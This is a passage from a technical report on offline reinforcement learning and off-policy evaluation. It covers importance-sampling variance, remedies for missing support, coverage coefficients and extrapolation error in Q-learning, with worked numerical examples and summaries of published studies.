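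Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, which the behaviour policy picks uniformly at random. For a deterministic target policy, the importance ratio at each step is either 2 or 0. Over 20 steps, a trajectory that matches the target policy throughout gets a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and every other trajectory gets zero. About one trajectory in a million matches. With 1,000 trajectories, the estimate is exactly zero in about 99.9% of datasets. In the remaining 0.1%, it is usually about 1,049 times the return of the one trajectory that matched. The estimate is therefore useless for any single dataset, even though it is correct on average over datasets.

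In general, if no single ratio exceeds C, the weight can reach Cᴴ, and Jiang and Xie's error bound grows with the square root of Cᴴ/n. The bound stays small when the target policy is close to the behaviour policy. If the target policy in the example took one action 52.5% of the time, each ratio would be at most 1.05, and the weight over 20 steps would be at most 2.7.

Two common refinements can still perform poorly over long horizons. One weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, since later actions cannot affect it. The other divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which introduces some bias to reduce variance. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of the first can still be of order 2ᴴ, and that the second can need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories to reduce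 its error by a constant. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that step-by-step weighting doesn't guarantee a lower variance than weighting whole trajectories.

Yet the one-state problem is easy, because a thousand trajectories contain about 10,000 records of each action, enough to estimate both rewards accurately. Importance sampling needs the data to contain whole trajectories like the target policy's, whereas methods that rely on state-action coverage need only the individual state-action pairs.

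### Restricting actions, filling in rewards, restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for missing support in one-step problems. The most direct is to forbid unsupported actions by setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest. The importance-sampling estimate is then unbiased for every remaining policy, with no assumption about the missing rewards. However, the learner can never choose an unsupported action, even if it is the best one and has worked well in many similar states. The system also has to compute the old logging policy's probabilities for each decision, and after several rounds of retraining, those of a sequence of old policies.

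Reward extrapolation keeps all the actions and adds an estimated reward for each unsupported one. The bias is then the average error of those estimates, weighted by how often the target policy takes the actions. A cautious analyst can fill in the lowest possible reward, which never overrates an unsupported action but may underrate good ones. Another option is to predict the rewards with a regression model fitted to the records. The doubly robust estimator does this implicitly. It starts from a fitted reward model and corrects it using weighted errors on the recorded actions. Unsupported actions have no recorded errors, so the model's predictions for them are left uncorrected. The result is accurate only if the model extrapolates well, an assumption that failed repeatedly in the last section.

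The third remedy allows unsupported actions but limits the learner to policies whose support divergence is at most some number κ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and κ is 0.1, missing support can bias the estimate by at most 0.1. Computing the divergence directly would mean checking every action in every state. However, the expected average weight and the divergence always add up to one, so the learner can estimate the divergence from the recorded propensities of the actions taken. In the example with actions a and b, every weight is 0.5, so the divergence is also 0.5. The estimate becomes noisy when some propensities are very small.

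The researchers tested these remedies on one-step decision problems built from an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset. They created missing support by setting propensities below 0.01 to zero. Forbidding actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best ones. Policy restriction and the doubly robust estimator did well on both datasets. When the researchers gave the regression model fewer input features, the doubly robust results got much worse, while policy restriction was unaffected because it uses no such model. They recommend policy restriction for practical use. Two datasets are weak evidence for a general ranking, but the doubly robust estimator's sensitivity to a poor regression model follows from the bias formula and should appear elsewhere too.

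### Bounds from smoothness

An analyst who wants to evaluate the original policy but doesn't trust a reward model to predict the missing rewards can report an interval for the policy's value. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, split the return into a part from supported actions, which importance sampling can estimate, and a part from unsupported ones. They assume that an action's mean reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states (a Lipschitz condition). Each supported state then limits the possible reward in an unsupported state, and the tightest limits give the interval.

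Suppose physicians never give drug B to patients over 70, and the target policy gives it to everyone. Eighty percent of the patients are 70 or younger, and B works for 65% of them, so they contribute 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 to the return. The other 20% are all 80 years old. B's success rate at age 70 is 0.6, and the analyst assumes that it changes by at most 0.15 per decade. The success rate at age 80 is then between 0.45 and 0.75, so these patients contribute between 0.09 and 0.15. The target policy's return is therefore between 0.61 and 0.67. Without the smoothness assumption, the success rate at 80 could be anything from 0 to 1, and the return could be anything from 0.52 to 0.72.

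The answer depends on L. If B's success rate could change by 0.3 per decade, the interval would widen to between 0.58 and 0.70. The data can show that L is too small, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment on a classification dataset. With L = 2, the intervals contained the true value, within a margin of 0.01, in 86% of trials with 5,000 records but under 10% of trials with 10,000, because the larger samples usually contradicted the assumption and left no valid interval. With L = 3, the intervals contained the true value, within the same margin, in 97% of trials with 10,000 records. But this check uses only supported states. If B becomes dangerous at 75, records of patients under 70 may not show it.

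Khan and colleagues also used records of news articles shown on Yahoo's front page, simulating a policy that never showed some articles to some users. A fitted model alone overestimated the value of the other policies they considered. When 16.8% of the data points lacked support, the smoothness intervals with L = 1 were 73.5% narrower than intervals that assumed only that clicks lie between 0 and 1. They were 91.5% narrower when 4.3% of the points lacked support. The method suits problems with few variables, because its error rate implies that halving the mean squared error takes about four times as much data with two variables and 32 times as much with eight, ignoring logarithmic factors.

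Intervals can also be useful for actions that are merely rare. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) shows that bounds that don't need positivity can be narrower than ordinary confidence intervals when some propensities are close to zero, because they avoid the huge weights that such propensities produce. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothness bounds to mixtures of continuous exposures and supplies confidence intervals. Koo and colleagues studied hypothetical reductions in pesticide exposure among women in California. Most of the pesticide classes were highly correlated, so many combinations were rare. For one poorly supported reduction, their analysis and one that assumed positivity reached different conclusions about the risk of high blood pressure. A learner can also choose the policy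 with the highest lower bound, which is a form of pessimism.

### Policies that never leave the support

Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2024), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, avoid the positivity assumption by changing the set of policies. For two options, treat or don't treat, let p(s) be the propensity of treatment. Their policies multiply the odds of treatment by a factor δ(s), which the learner chooses for each state:

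π(treat | s) = δ(s) p(s) / [ δ(s) p(s) + 1 − p(s) ]

If physicians treat 10% of patients in some state, a factor of δ = 3 raises this to 25%. If they treat nobody or everyone, the probability stays at zero or one for every δ. Every policy in the set therefore has support by construction, and the data identify its value if there is no unmeasured confounding and, as is standard to assume, each patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment.

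In simulations with 1,000 patients, half of whom had propensities below 0.06, the standard methods learned the worst policies on average. Two of the three new estimators learned the best, while the third, which used only weighting, gave results that varied a lot from run to run. The team also used hospital records of patients with diabetes, but simulated the outcomes because nobody can observe what the other treatment would have done. Both tests included a fairness constraint, and the standard methods chose among all-or-nothing rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of positivity.

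These policies can still rely on rare actions. With a propensity of 0.001 and δ = 1,000, the policy treats half the patients, and each treated record gets a weight of about 500. The guarantees assume that δ stays bounded. The method also cannot show that a treatment nobody has received would be better. Koo and colleagues describe this kind of reply as changing the scientific question, and an analyst then has to ask whether the new question is still worth answering. It may well be for a hospital that wants to adjust current practice, but not for one considering a new drug.

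### New actions and sharp cut-offs

A new drug or a newly released song has no records. In *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms* (2020), London and Joachims show that when some actions are new, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the reward model's average error on those actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. They bound the model's error using domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and applied to another. The bound depends mainly on the model's error on the records, how well any single model in the class could fit both old and new actions, and the discrepancy between the two distributions.

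The discrepancy is large if two models in the class can make nearly the same predictions for recorded actions but different predictions for new ones. An analyst can estimate it from descriptions of the new actions, without their rewards, and can reduce it by giving more weight to records that resemble those actions. But the term for the best single model remains unknown until someone tries the new actions. The weights also depend on the target policy, which in policy learning depends on the reward model being trained with those weights. To deal with this circularity, London and Joachims suggest training the model for an intermediate policy that is likely to be close to the final one.

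Strict rules create a different gap. If physicians give B to every patient whose reading is above 160 and A to everyone else, no patient has positive propensities for both drugs. Patients just above and just below 160 are nearly alike, so comparing them estimates the difference between the drugs near the cut-off. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-Generating Policies*, use such comparisons to evaluate any target policy, on the strong assumption that the difference between two actions is the same in every state. If that difference varies, their estimate applies only near the cut-off, which may be good enough for a policy that moves the cut-off slightly. They applied the method to coupon offers at the online marketplace Mercari and predicted that giving coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

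Scientific knowledge can also be used where the data lack support. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) considers multi-step treatment and separates patients whose entire planned course has support in the data from those who might reach a step without it. It uses the records for the first group and a model of the underlying mechanism for the second, so the estimate for the second group is only as good as that model.

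### States that are possible but rare

Even when every action has ample support, a target policy may spend much of its time in states that the behaviour policy seldom visits. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, study this problem for one long trajectory of T steps. They use ω(s), the target policy's long-run frequency of visiting state s divided by the behaviour policy's, instead of multiplying ratios over time. Earlier guarantees required ω to stay below a fixed number, a condition that can fail in very simple systems with infinitely many states.

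Their example is a queue in which the target policy increases the rate of arrivals. In the standard queueing model, the probability of finding k people in the queue is (1 − ρ)ρᵏ, where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If ρ is 0.5 under the behaviour policy and 0.6 under the target policy, then ω is 0.8 × 1.2ᵏ. This is about 5 for a queue of ten and 190 for a queue of thirty, and it grows without limit. But long queues are so rare in the data that the average of ω² is only about 1.14. If the target policy raised ρ to 0.8, that average would be infinite.

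Mehrabi and Wager cap ω at a level that rises with T and use the capped weights in a doubly robust estimator. The cap introduces some bias but prevents a few extreme weights from dominating. If the average of ω raised to some power slightly above 2 is finite, as in the milder example, the mean squared error shrinks as 1/T, the same rate as under the stronger assumption. In the example with ρ = 0.8, it shrinks more slowly, at about T to the power −0.64. Both rates require sufficiently accurate estimates of ω and of the value function. Mehrabi and Wager show that, for one broad class of problems, no estimator can achieve a better rate than theirs, apart from a logarithmic factor in a borderline case. These results also require the ratio of action probabilities to stay below a fixed number in every state, so the method handles rare states but not missing actions.

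## How coverage coefficients carry error from the data to a policy

Positivity distinguishes pairs that the data could contain from pairs they never will. It doesn't tell an analyst how far to trust an estimate for a pair that makes up one record in a thousand. A coverage coefficient does this by comparing how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the data. In its simplest form it is the largest such ratio:

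C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

By convention, 0/0 counts as zero and a positive number divided by zero as infinity, so C_π is infinite if the policy visits a pair outside the support. C_π is always at least 1 because both distributions sum to one. Many papers call it a concentrability coefficient. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work by Munos in 2003.

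### An error of 0.001 and a ratio of 1,000

Let e(s, a) be any error that is never negative, such as |r̂ − r| or its square. Then

E_{d^π}[e] = Σ d^π e = Σ (d^π/d^D) d^D e ≤ C_π Σ d^D e = C_π E_{d^D}[e]

The second step multiplies and divides by d^D, as importance sampling does, and the third replaces every ratio with the largest one. So the average error on the pairs a policy visits is at most C_π times the average error on the data.

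In the earlier two-action example, b makes up 0.1% of the data and the mean error is 0.001. The policy that always takes b has a coefficient of 1,000, so the lemma limits its error to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Its actual error is 1, so no tighter bound is possible in this case. The policy that always takes a has a coefficient of about 1.001, which limits its error to about 0.001.

If b becomes rarer, the mean error falls and the coefficient rises by the same factor, so the bound is still 1. Although both actions have support throughout, this bound is uninformative when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the error cannot exceed 1 anyway. With the same mean error and a coefficient of 10, the lemma would guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

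### From Bellman errors to a return

With many steps, the analyst usually has an estimate f of the value function and wants to know how far off the resulting estimate of the return is. Write J_f(π) for the average of f over starting states and the policy's first actions. If f were exactly Q^π, this would equal J(π). The Bellman error measures how badly f violates the Bellman equation at one pair:

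e_f(s, a) = f(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ E[ f(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π

Jiang and Xie base their analysis on an exact identity:

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[ e_f ] / (1 − γ)

To prove it, let fₜ and rₜ be the averages of f and of the reward at step t when π makes every choice. By the definition of occupancy,

E_{d^π}[ e_f ] = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ ( fₜ − rₜ − γfₜ₊₁ )

The −γf₁ from step 0 cancels the +γf₁ from step 1, the −γ²f₂ from step 1 cancels the +γ²f₂ from step 2, and so on. This leaves only f₀, which is J_f(π), and the discounted rewards, which sum to J(π).

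With γ = 0.9, an average Bellman error of 0.02 makes the estimated return too high by 0.2. If the error is +0.02 on half of the policy's visits and −0.02 on the other half, the errors cancel and the estimated return is correct. An older result bounds the error of f by its largest Bellman error on any pair, divided by 1 − γ. This bound is hard to use with large state spaces, because fitting a function to data controls only an average error. The identity uses only the average error over the pairs that π visits, and the lemma connects this to the average error over the data.

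### How many records a policy needs

Combining the two results gives a chain of inequalities:

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ E_{d^π}|e_f| / (1 − γ) ≤ √E_{d^π}[e_f²] / (1 − γ) ≤ √C_π · √E_{d^D}[e_f²] / (1 − γ)

The first step drops the signs, the second uses the fact that a mean is never larger than the root mean square, and the third applies the lemma to squared errors. Jiang and Xie then bound the last root for a method that searches a finite class F of candidate functions for the one with the smallest estimated Bellman error. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

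|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π log(|F|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of records and V_max is the largest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ) if rewards run from 0 to 1.

The coefficient divides the sample size, so n records with a coefficient of 50 are worth about as much as n/50 records drawn from the policy's own visits. The logarithm accounts for searching many candidate functions, and it grows slowly. With δ = 0.05, going from a million functions to a trillion less than doubles the data needed. The horizon has a much larger effect. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors that add up over the steps, and V_max contains another. Doubling the effective horizon from ten visits to twenty therefore multiplies the error by four, and offsetting this takes 16 times as much data. Keeping the error at the same fraction of the largest return takes only four times as much.

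This is still much better than importance sampling. In the earlier one-state problem, a single trajectory's weight could exceed a million, but C_π is only 2 because the target policy always takes the same action, which makes up half the data.

The bound also assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that F contains the one-step Bellman update of each of its members. Without it, the method may be unable to distinguish a large Bellman error from randomness in the next state. Completeness is a separate requirement from coverage, so a small C_π does not compensate for a class that lacks these updates.

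### One policy or all of them

When a learner picks the policy with the highest estimated return, its regret is at most the error for the comparison policy plus the error for the policy it chose, as in the one-step case. The chosen policy isn't known in advance, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate, and C_π becomes the largest coefficient among them. All-policy coverage requires this largest coefficient to be small, while single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient only for the comparison policy.

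The all-policy coefficient can be much larger than the single-policy coefficient. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a problem with two actions in which the behaviour policy usually takes the good one. Finding a good policy should be easy, but the all-policy coefficient is huge because one candidate policy always takes the bad action. The example with actions a and b has this form, with a single-policy coefficient of 1.001 for the best policy and an all-policy coefficient of 1,000. A learner that only maximises the fitted reward still chooses b, so good coverage of the best policy helps only if the algorithm uses it, as pessimistic algorithms do.

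All-policy coverage is hard to get even when the data are collected for that purpose. Che gives the example of the game Go, where almost every state-action pair is reachable by some policy. Data spread evenly over all the pairs would cover every policy, but the coefficient would grow with the number of pairs. Records of human driving, by contrast, cover little beyond what human drivers do.

A single-policy guarantee holds against any comparison policy, not only the best one. Suppose the error term is 0.01 × √C_π, where C_π is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The best policy earns 0.9 but has a coefficient of 400, and another policy earns 0.8 with a coefficient of 4. Comparison with the best policy guarantees that the learned policy's return is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, but comparison with the second policy gives a higher bound of 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78. An all-policy guarantee uses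 the worst candidate's coefficient. If that coefficient is 10,000, the error term is 1, which exceeds even the best policy's return and makes the guarantee uninformative.

### When every history is its own state

Suppose physicians choose between two drugs at each of 20 visits, and the state is the full list of drugs given so far. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible courses of treatment, each ending in a different state-action pair. Under any data distribution, the probabilities of these final pairs sum to at most one, so at least one pair has a probability of 1/1,048,576 or less. Some policy reaches that pair with certainty, so that policy's coverage coefficient at the last visit is at least 1,048,576. In a problem of this kind with |A| actions and H steps, some policy has a coefficient of at least |A|ᴴ.

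No choice of data removes this difficulty, because it comes from the environment as well as the records. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which every final state-action pair gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except for one that does so with probability ½ + ε. Even a learner that can run its own experiments needs on the order of |A|ᴴ/ε² samples to find the better pair.

A single policy can still be well covered in the same tree. If physicians give drug A 95% of the time at every visit, about 36% of patients receive it at all 20 visits, and the policy of always giving A has a coverage coefficient of about 2.8 at the last visit.

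The one-state problem has just as many action sequences, but all its records are about the same state. Treating a patient's whole history as the state restores the Markov assumption, but it also turns the problem into a tree, so records with different histories are no longer about the same state.

### Environments that allow broad coverage

Some environments fall between a single state and a full tree because they have very many states but simple dynamics. Chen and Jiang consider a robot that sees camera images of a grid. The number of possible images is enormous, but each image depends only on the hidden cell the robot occupies. They prove that some data distribution covers every policy with a coefficient equal to the number of hidden cells times the number of actions. With 100 cells and four actions, the coefficient is 400, however many images there are.

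The same holds for low-rank decision processes, in which the transition probabilities factor into two lists of d numbers:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)ψ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)ψ_d(s′)

After the first step, the distribution of states under any policy is a weighted combination of the same d functions ψ. We can therefore pick d policies whose state distributions can be combined, with weights between −1 and 1, to give the distribution of any other policy. So no policy visits a state more than d times as often as an equal mixture of those d policies. Choosing actions uniformly at random in the mixture's states multiplies this bound by |A|, so the all-policy coefficient is at most d|A|, as Jiang and Xie report.

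These results show that a good dataset exists, but a hospital's records may cover very little of even a simple environment, because its physicians were not following those d policies.

### Covering directions instead of pairs

So far an unseen pair has meant an infinite coefficient, since C_π allows for any error function at all. An analyst who is willing to restrict the function can do better. Suppose half the patients in a dataset received only drug A, half received only drug B, and nobody received both. Describe each treatment by two features, (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for the combination, and assume that the expected fall in blood pressure is linear in them:

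r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a)

If A lowers blood pressure by 10 points and B by 6, the combination lowers it by 16. The data determine the effects of A and B, so they also determine the effect of the combination, which no patient has had.

The feature covariance matrix Σ_D, the average of φφᵀ over the data, measures how well the data cover each direction in feature space. The coverage coefficient of a state-action pair with features φ is φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ. Here Σ_D = ½I, so Σ_D⁻¹ = 2I, and the pair with features (1, 1) has a coefficient of 2 + 2 = 4, although its density ratio is infinite.

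The coefficient of 4 means that the records estimate the combination's result as precisely as a quarter as many patients on the combination itself would. Suppose there are 1,000 records and individual results have a standard deviation of 12 points. The estimates for A and B each rest on 500 patients and have a standard error of 0.54. Their errors are independent, so their sum has a standard error of 0.76, the same as 250 patients on the combination would give.

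The coefficient also rises when coverage is poor. If only 1% of the patients had received B, it would be about 101, and if none had, it would be infinite, because the data would contain no information about θ₂. The coefficient depends on distance as well as direction. Ten times the usual dose of A has features (10, 0) and a coefficient of 200, even though half the patients received A.

In a one-step problem, the data has to cover only a policy's mean feature vector. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* that the error bound for a single fixed policy doesn't depend on the number of features, because the estimate has to be accurate in only one direction. Guarantees that hold for every direction at once, which are useful when searching over policies, do depend on the number of features.

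### Squared errors and average errors

The same idea works for any function class. The proof of the sample-size bound used C_π only to compare the Bellman errors of functions in F under two distributions, so it can use that comparison directly. Jiang and Xie define one coefficient from squared errors and another from average errors:

C_sq = max over f in F of E_{d^π}[e_f²] / E_{d^D}[e_f²]

C_avg = max over f in F of ( E_{d^π}[e_f] )² / E_{d^D}[e_f²]

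C_avg is at most C_sq, which is at most C_π. With linear features and Bellman completeness, C_sq is small if the data cover every direction that the policy's features take, and C_avg is small if they cover the policy's mean feature vector.

C_avg and C_sq can differ widely. Suppose 99% of the data have features (1, 0) and 1% have (0, 1), while a policy in a one-step problem takes pairs with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. Any error in θ₂ makes the estimated reward too high for one pair and too low for the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the policy's return. C_avg is 1.01, but C_sq is 100. The return estimate is reliable, but which of the two pairs is better depends entirely on θ₂, which the data hardly determine.

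C_avg can be smaller than the largest ratio even if F contains every possible function. In that case, it equals the average squared ratio, E_{d^D}[(d^π/d^D)²], which can be small even when the ratio has no upper limit, as in Mehrabi and Wager's milder queueing example.

### Features over many steps

Covering the feature directions is no longer enough in multi-step problems if the function class contains the true value function but lacks completeness. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) give a multi-step example similar to the (1, 1) example. The data cover all d directions as evenly as possible, but each step has an unseen state whose features combine d/2 of the logged directions. Predicting that state's value multiplies the error by √(d/2), and the estimate for the preceding step uses this prediction. With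 eight features, the error doubles at every step and grows about a million-fold over twenty steps.

Amortila and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a coefficient for this setting. To compute it, we fit the best linear prediction of the next step's features from the current ones, then apply that prediction repeatedly, starting from the policy's average first features. The discounted average of the results replaces the policy's mean feature vector in the usual coefficient. Under Bellman completeness, the linear prediction is exact and the two coefficients are equal.

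Otherwise the two can differ greatly. For a single feature whose starting value and mean square in the data are both 1, with γ = 0.9, the coefficient is 1 if the fitted prediction leaves the feature unchanged at each step. If the prediction multiplies the feature by 1.1 at each step, the discounted average is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 and the coefficient is 100. As the multiplier approaches 1/γ, about 1.11, the coefficient grows without limit, even if the real feature never leaves its normal range.

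### When the linear model is wrong

Suppose the two blood-pressure drugs act partly on the same mechanism, so that together they lower the reading by 12 points instead of 16. The records still fit the linear model perfectly because none of them involves both drugs. The coverage coefficient is still 4, and collecting more records of the same kind narrows the interval around the incorrect prediction of 16. Feature coverage bounds the error due to chance, assuming the linear model also holds for the unseen pair. Extrapolation is justified only to the extent that other evidence, such as pharmacology or a trial of the combination, supports that assumption.

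The problem remains even when a model is nearly right everywhere. In this example, the linear function with effects of 8⅔ and 4⅔ is within 1⅓ points of the truth for all three treatments. But fitting the records gives effects of 10 and 6, and an error of 4 on the combination, which is three times as large. No method can guarantee a smaller error, since a true effect of 20 would fit the same records and lie just as close to some linear function. With ten drugs recorded separately and one treatment combining them all, the coefficient is 100 and the unavoidable error can reach 11 times the model's own error.

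Bounded density ratios offer better protection. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show that ordinary least squares can do badly even with unlimited data and a function in the class that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Suppose one candidate is wrong by 0.02 everywhere, and another is exactly right on 99% of the data and wrong by slightly less than 0.2 on the remaining 1%. The second has a slightly lower mean squared error, so least squares selects it. A policy that visits only the 1% has a coefficient of 100, and its squared error is nearly 100 times what it would be with the first candidate.

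Their alternative compares candidates in pairs, counting only the records on which the two predictions differ by at least some threshold, and picks the candidate whose worst comparison is best. With a threshold of 0.06, only the 1% counts in this example, and the first candidate is clearly better there. In general, the squared error under the new distribution is at most 17ε² plus a term that shrinks as the data grow, and the density ratio affects only the second term. The same change to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm removes a factor of √C from the part of the regret that more data cannot reduce, where C is the all-policy coefficient.

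This method does not yet appear practical to compute for large classes. The improvement also does not extend to feature coverage. Earlier lower bounds imply that when the data cover only the feature directions, an error of order ε times the square root of the coefficient can remain no matter how many records there are.

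## How value learning spreads errors from unseen actions

A learner can have the correct reward for every record and assign badly wrong values, even to actions with thousands of records. Most value-learning methods use bootstrapping, which means they fit one value estimate to a target that contains another. If the second estimate is for an action missing from the data, its error passes into the value of an action that the data cover well.

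### Where unseen actions enter

Q-learning is a standard method for estimating the value of acting optimally. For each record (s, a, r, s′), it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The record supplies the reward and the next state, but the maximum runs over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, identifies this maximum as the dangerous step in offline learning. When actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, finding the maximum exactly is impractical. Actor-critic methods instead train a second network to output actions with high estimated values and use its action in the target, but that action may also be missing from the data.

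Suppose physicians often give drug A at a first visit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the treatment. Equally often they give drug B, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second visit. At the second visit they always give drug C, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the treatment. Drug D would do the same, but the network estimates its value at 2. With γ = 0.9, the target for B is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the learned policy selects B over A. The data include many correct rewards for both A and B, and the error comes entirely from the estimate for D, which no physician has given at the second visit.

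The error shrinks by a factor of γ at each step back along a chain of visits like this, but it can build up when the process returns to the same state.

### How 0.1 becomes 9.9

Suppose a single state always leads back to itself and γ is 0.99. The data contain only action a, which always earns 0. The other action, b, would earn −1 each time, so the best policy always takes a, and a's true value is 0. If the network always rates b 0.1 above a, each update sets

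Q(a) ← 0 + 0.99 × [ Q(a) + 0.1 ]

Starting from zero, Q(a) becomes 0.099, then 0.197, then 0.294. After 100 updates it is about 6.3, and it converges to 0.099/0.01 = 9.9. In general, a constant gap g produces an error of γg/(1 − γ), or 99 times the gap in this example. The final policy always takes b, with a predicted return of 10 and a true return of −100.

The training error does not reveal the problem. At convergence, Q(a) is 9.9 and its target is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the Bellman error on the data is zero. The Bellman error at b is 10 − (−1 + 9.9) = 1.1. Dividing this error by 1 − γ gives 110, the difference between the predicted and true returns, consistent with the identity in the last section.

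The gap can persist because the two estimates share network weights, so raising Q(a) also raises Q(b). A table has a separate entry for each state-action pair, so updating Q(a) leaves Q(b) unchanged. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a modified problem, in which every unrecorded action ends the process with a reward equal to its initial estimate. If b's entry starts at 0.1, it stays there, and Q(a) settles at 0.099. With a network, the gap can also grow. If Q(b) is always 0.1 plus 1.02 times Q(a), each update multiplies Q(a) by about 1.01 and adds 0.099, so the values grow without limit.

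### Which new data would correct it

An online learner would try b, receive −1 and lower its estimate of b's value. Giving an offline learner a million more records of a would only confirm that a earns 0 and leads back to the same state, which it had already learned correctly. The target for Q(a) would still contain the untested Q(b).

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an operator deciding whether to keep running a machine as it wears out. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a long record contains little data on running a badly worn machine. Data from an operator who tolerates more risk would have a different gap.

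The source of the data can matter more than the amount. When Ostrovski and colleagues let their passive Atari agent generate 10% to 20% of its own training data, the performance gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% the gap disappeared. Giving the passive agent a larger store of the active agent's past games mostly delayed its decline, and training it more on the same data made it perform worse.

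### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, could learn from fixed data. They trained new agents on three datasets that other DDPG agents had generated by controlling a simulated hopping robot. One of these experiments, called "concurrent", is the paired comparison described at the start of this report.

| Dataset | How the team collected it | Result for the new agent |
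|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Kept all one million steps of another agent's training, with heavy random noise in its actions | Performed much worse than the agent that collected the data; value estimates were highly unstable |
| Concurrent | Trained both agents together for one million steps on the controlling agent's experience, with lighter noise | Performed much worse in every trial; value estimates diverged while the controlling agent's stayed stable |
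| Imitation | Recorded one million steps from a trained expert | Soon chose actions unlike the expert's; value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn |

The expert's data contain very good behaviour but little information about what happens when the robot acts differently, so the network has little data to correct its guesses about other actions. The final-buffer result is more surprising because the team had added the heavy noise to get broad coverage.

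Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three related causes. Absent data means the learner has too few records near the next state and action to estimate their value. Model bias arises when next states are random and the recorded ones are unrepresentative. For example, if a drug causes a severe reaction in one patient in a hundred, ten records will probably contain none. Training mismatch means the fit puts most weight on common state-action pairs, so it may be poor on pairs that the current policy prefers. Giving those pairs more weight helps only if the dataset contains them. Model bias and training mismatch can also affect recorded actions, so the term "extrapolation error" covers more than errors on unseen actions.

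The basic finding has held up on other tasks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on several Atari games, with data from a single behaviour policy. The methods did worse than both that policy and an online learner, and the paper links the failures to unstable value estimates. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same gap on simpler control tasks as in their Atari comparison described earlier. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still attributes overestimation to errors in the estimated values of unfamiliar next actions, which accumulate through the updates.

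Ostrovski and colleagues contrast this failure with earlier successes on Atari data from entire training runs. Those datasets had 200 million transitions, while the passive agent learned from a replay buffer of one million. They suggest that dataset size explains the difference. But data from an entire training run also comes from many policies, so the comparison is not evidence that more data from one policy would be enough.

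### What remains without bootstrapping

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) call this mechanism "bootstrapping error" and identify it as a key source of instability. Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much of the failure it explains by training the passive agent on the same states, actions and target values as the active agent, with the active agent supplying the targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games.

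They also repeated their copied-agent experiment without bootstrapping, fitting the copy to the returns the original policy earned. The copy's estimates were accurate on the data as a whole but often wrong for unusual actions, and its play collapsed as badly as before. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it. The network's generalisation to poorly covered actions appears to matter more. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer with the active agent and trained only that layer, it performed as well as the active agent.

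The two worked examples help explain this result. In the loop, fitting observed returns would give Q(a) = 0 and Q(b) = 0.1. The learner would still choose b and earn −100, so bootstrapping changes the estimated values but not the choice. In the drug example, fitting observed returns would correctly rate A at 1 and B at 0, so bootstrapping causes the wrong choice between these two well-recorded actions.

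### Noise on well-recorded actions

Values can also be too high when every action has many records. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives the standard reason:

E[ max_a Q̂(s, a) ] ≥ max_a E[ Q̂(s, a) ]

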